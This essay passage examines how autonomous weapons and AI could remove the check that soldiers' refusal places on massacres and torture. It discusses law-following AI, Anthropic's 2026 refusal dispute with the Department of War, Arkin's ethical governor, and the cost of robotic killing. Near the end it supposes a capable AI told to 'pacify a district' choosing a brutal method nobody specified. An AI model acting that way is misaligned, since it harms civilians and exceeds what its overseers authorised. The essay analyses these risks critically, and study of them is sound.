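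Automation could decide whether a massacre happens when a leader's forces might defect, because it would remove the limit set by their likely refusal. Suppose a president wants the army to fire on a crowd, and that it would kill 2,000 people if it obeyed. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it will change sides, in which case he would lose power and nobody would die. If he gives the order, the expected toll is 600. But a president who expects to lose power probably won't give it, so the toll may well be zero. With 200 machines that each killed ten people, he could kill all 2,000 in a day, though he would need more machines to hold off the army.

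The death toll could also stay low for a worse reason. If everyone knows the machines will fire, most people may stay at home, and the president may rule for decades without a massacre.

Whoever ordered the killing would still depend on technicians, and a technician who can switch the machines off is harder to replace than a man with a rifle. But there would be far fewer technicians than soldiers, and they could work far from the killing. Milgram's results for people who only assisted while someone else gave the shocks suggest that it would be unwise to count on technicians to refuse.

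Torture has to be measured in hours as well as victims. In a prison with 100 prisoners, 20 torturers who each work 40 hours a week can inflict at most 800 hours of torture a week, or eight hours per prisoner. Twenty machines that never stopped could inflict 3,360 hours a week, or almost 34 per prisoner. A determined regime could match that by employing 84 torturers in shifts, so for a large state the machines would mostly reduce the number of staff needed. For someone who had few helpers, or who could not trust those helpers to keep a secret, the machines would remove a limit on duration.

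Torturers have also found ways to prolong suffering without tiring themselves much. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that the CIA had kept detainees awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in stress positions and at times with their hands shackled above their heads. How long torture lasts also depends on its purpose. An interrogator at S-21 wanted a confession and had no use for more hours once he had it, whereas a ruler who wanted revenge would not have that reason to stop.

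### Machines built to refuse

One objection is that developers could build machines to refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the person they work for tells them to. They worry that otherwise people could obtain "AI henchmen" without the scruples or fear of prison that restrain human accomplices.

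Refusal by machines could be a stronger limit than refusal by people. When a fifth of a firing squad dropped out, the others did the shooting. If an army ran on thousands of copies of one model and that model would not shoot civilians, the leader would lose them all at once, as in a mass defection. The same uniformity is dangerous if the model complies, because no copy would refuse. A leader could also find out in advance whether the model would obey, by giving it the order in a simulation. East Germany's leaders could not test their militiamen like that, and their uncertainty helped hold them back.

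A machine that followed the law would not always help the victims. Under Soviet law in 1932, it would have made the famine worse by helping to punish people for taking grain. Forethought suggests a more specific rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising. This would keep human reluctance where it has done the most good. The rule would have covered the marchers in Leipzig and the Tutsi in Rwanda, but not the Jews of the occupied Soviet Union, who were not German citizens. A government could also get around it by redefining who is a citizen, as Germany did in 1941 when it stripped the Jews it deported of their citizenship.

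The best reply to the objection is that whoever controls the machines may be able to retrain them or buy others. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but hopes that some would survive because other powerful people would defend them. It also hopes that many potential plotters are opportunists who would never try without an easy chance. It proposes requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of weapons, perhaps with a court able to veto them. These measures would do more in a democracy than in a country where one person already appoints the officials and judges.

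Legislators have mostly asked for machines that people can control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, ways to stop them, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The weapons would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict. Taken literally, that could mean not carrying out an order to shoot civilians, but an officer able to take manual control could shoot them anyway. Human control guards well against malfunctions, but it is a weak protection against a commander who wants a massacre. The records would still make the crime harder to hide.

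### The dispute over Anthropic's limits in 2026

The companies that make AI models can also refuse to supply them for some uses. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. Anthropic, which already supplied its models for classified work, would not agree.

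In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day, but objected that current AI was not reliable enough to run them and that, without proper oversight, they could not exercise the judgment that professional soldiers do. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, and said it would help the military move to another supplier if necessary. The limit on autonomous weapons was therefore mostly meant to prevent error rather than atrocity, and by Amodei's reasoning Anthropic could lift it once the technology and oversight improved.

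By 2 March a competitor, OpenAI, had reached an agreement. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI claims that this wording locks in current law. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) dispute that in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* If they are right, the department could loosen the restriction by changing its own policy. OpenAI also said it would run the model only in the cloud, with its own safety checks, and not install it on devices that might serve as autonomous weapons. This may be a firmer limit than the contract's wording, since a new policy would not by itself put the model on a drone.

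The Department of War punished Anthropic for refusing by designating it a supply chain risk, cancelling its contracts and barring other contractors from using it as a subcontractor (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a second law that the government had also used.

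Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A commander may well not know in advance whether a machine that can refuse orders will refuse only unlawful ones, so armies have a respectable reason to want machines that never refuse. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November.

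The government also argues from principle. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in a post reproduced in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Nobody elected Anthropic, so this argument is strong where courts and a legislature can restrain the commander-in-chief, but it is much weaker under a ruler whom nobody can restrain.

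Anthropic was in a similar position to Josef Sibille in Belarus, who could keep his own company from shooting Jews but could not stop the one stationed nearby. A supplier's refusal will prevent little if competitors offer a model nearly as good. Of Anthropic's two limits, the one on surveillance might matter more for preventing atrocity, because killers have often had more trouble finding victims than finding men to shoot them.

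### Crimes that robots might not commit

Human soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually behave better in battle than people do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target has been clearly identified. It would not rape anyone, avenge a dead friend or shoot in a panic. Arkin proposed software he called an "ethical governor", which would stop a weapon from firing if the attack would break the laws of war.

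Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone in Hugh Thompson's place at My Lai. It could show the soldiers that the villagers were unarmed, or report the soldiers to headquarters if they kept killing. But when Thompson tried to explain, Lieutenant Calley told him to mind his own business, and Calley could just as easily have ignored a drone or shot it down. To do what Thompson did, the drone would have to be able to threaten the soldiers. Probasco and Jang do not recommend giving a drone that ability. They also see signs that Russian and Chinese leaders might use machines to avoid relying on junior soldiers whose training or judgment the leaders doubt.

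Arkin's argument is convincing for armies whose commanders want to obey the law. The soldiers at My Lai were angry because their company had suffered dozens of casualties, and robots would not have felt that anger. But robots' lack of emotion would protect civilians much less from leaders who want them killed. In Rwanda, the killers raped enormous numbers of women, often before murdering them. An automated genocide might involve far less rape but just as many deaths.

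Automation would also remove the people who do more than their leaders ask. The unit at Marcinkance was supposed to deport the village's Jews but shot them instead. Obedient machines would have put them on a train, probably to a death camp, so obedience would have saved few of them. It might have saved more people in Rwanda, where larger crowds joined an attack if the victim was rich, because machines would not have joined in to take the victim's cattle. However, if a leader told a capable AI system to pacify a district and left the method open, it might choose a brutal one that nobody had specified.

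### Other limits on killing

Cost would restrain a gang more than a government. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 as production grows. The 500 machines that matched the men's pace in the first case would need 18 days to kill 90,000 trapped people. Running them day and night would cost about $3.9 million at $18 an hour, or $216,000 at $1. Robots could not yet do such work unaided, and the estimate is rough, but almost any state could easily afford it.

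Outsiders could still limit the killing as long as they had machines too. Foreign or rebel armies ended the killing in Nazi-occupied Europe, Cambodia and Rwanda. Forethought fears that very rapid progress could let one country dominate all the others, which would leave no one able to intervene.

Leaders also stop the killing when they have what they want, as the Indonesian army did while it still held hundreds of thousands of prisoners. Robots would not change that directly, but they could change what leaders want people for. The German army and civil administration protected Lithuania's last Jewish workers for a time because they needed the labour. A regime with robot workers would have no such need. Forethought similarly argues that a government that lived off AI revenue rather than taxes would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as sometimes happens in oil-rich countries.

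Robots that replace factory workers could therefore endanger people whom armed robots alone would not have killed. But being useful never reliably protected people, and it did not save the workers of Brest-Litovsk.
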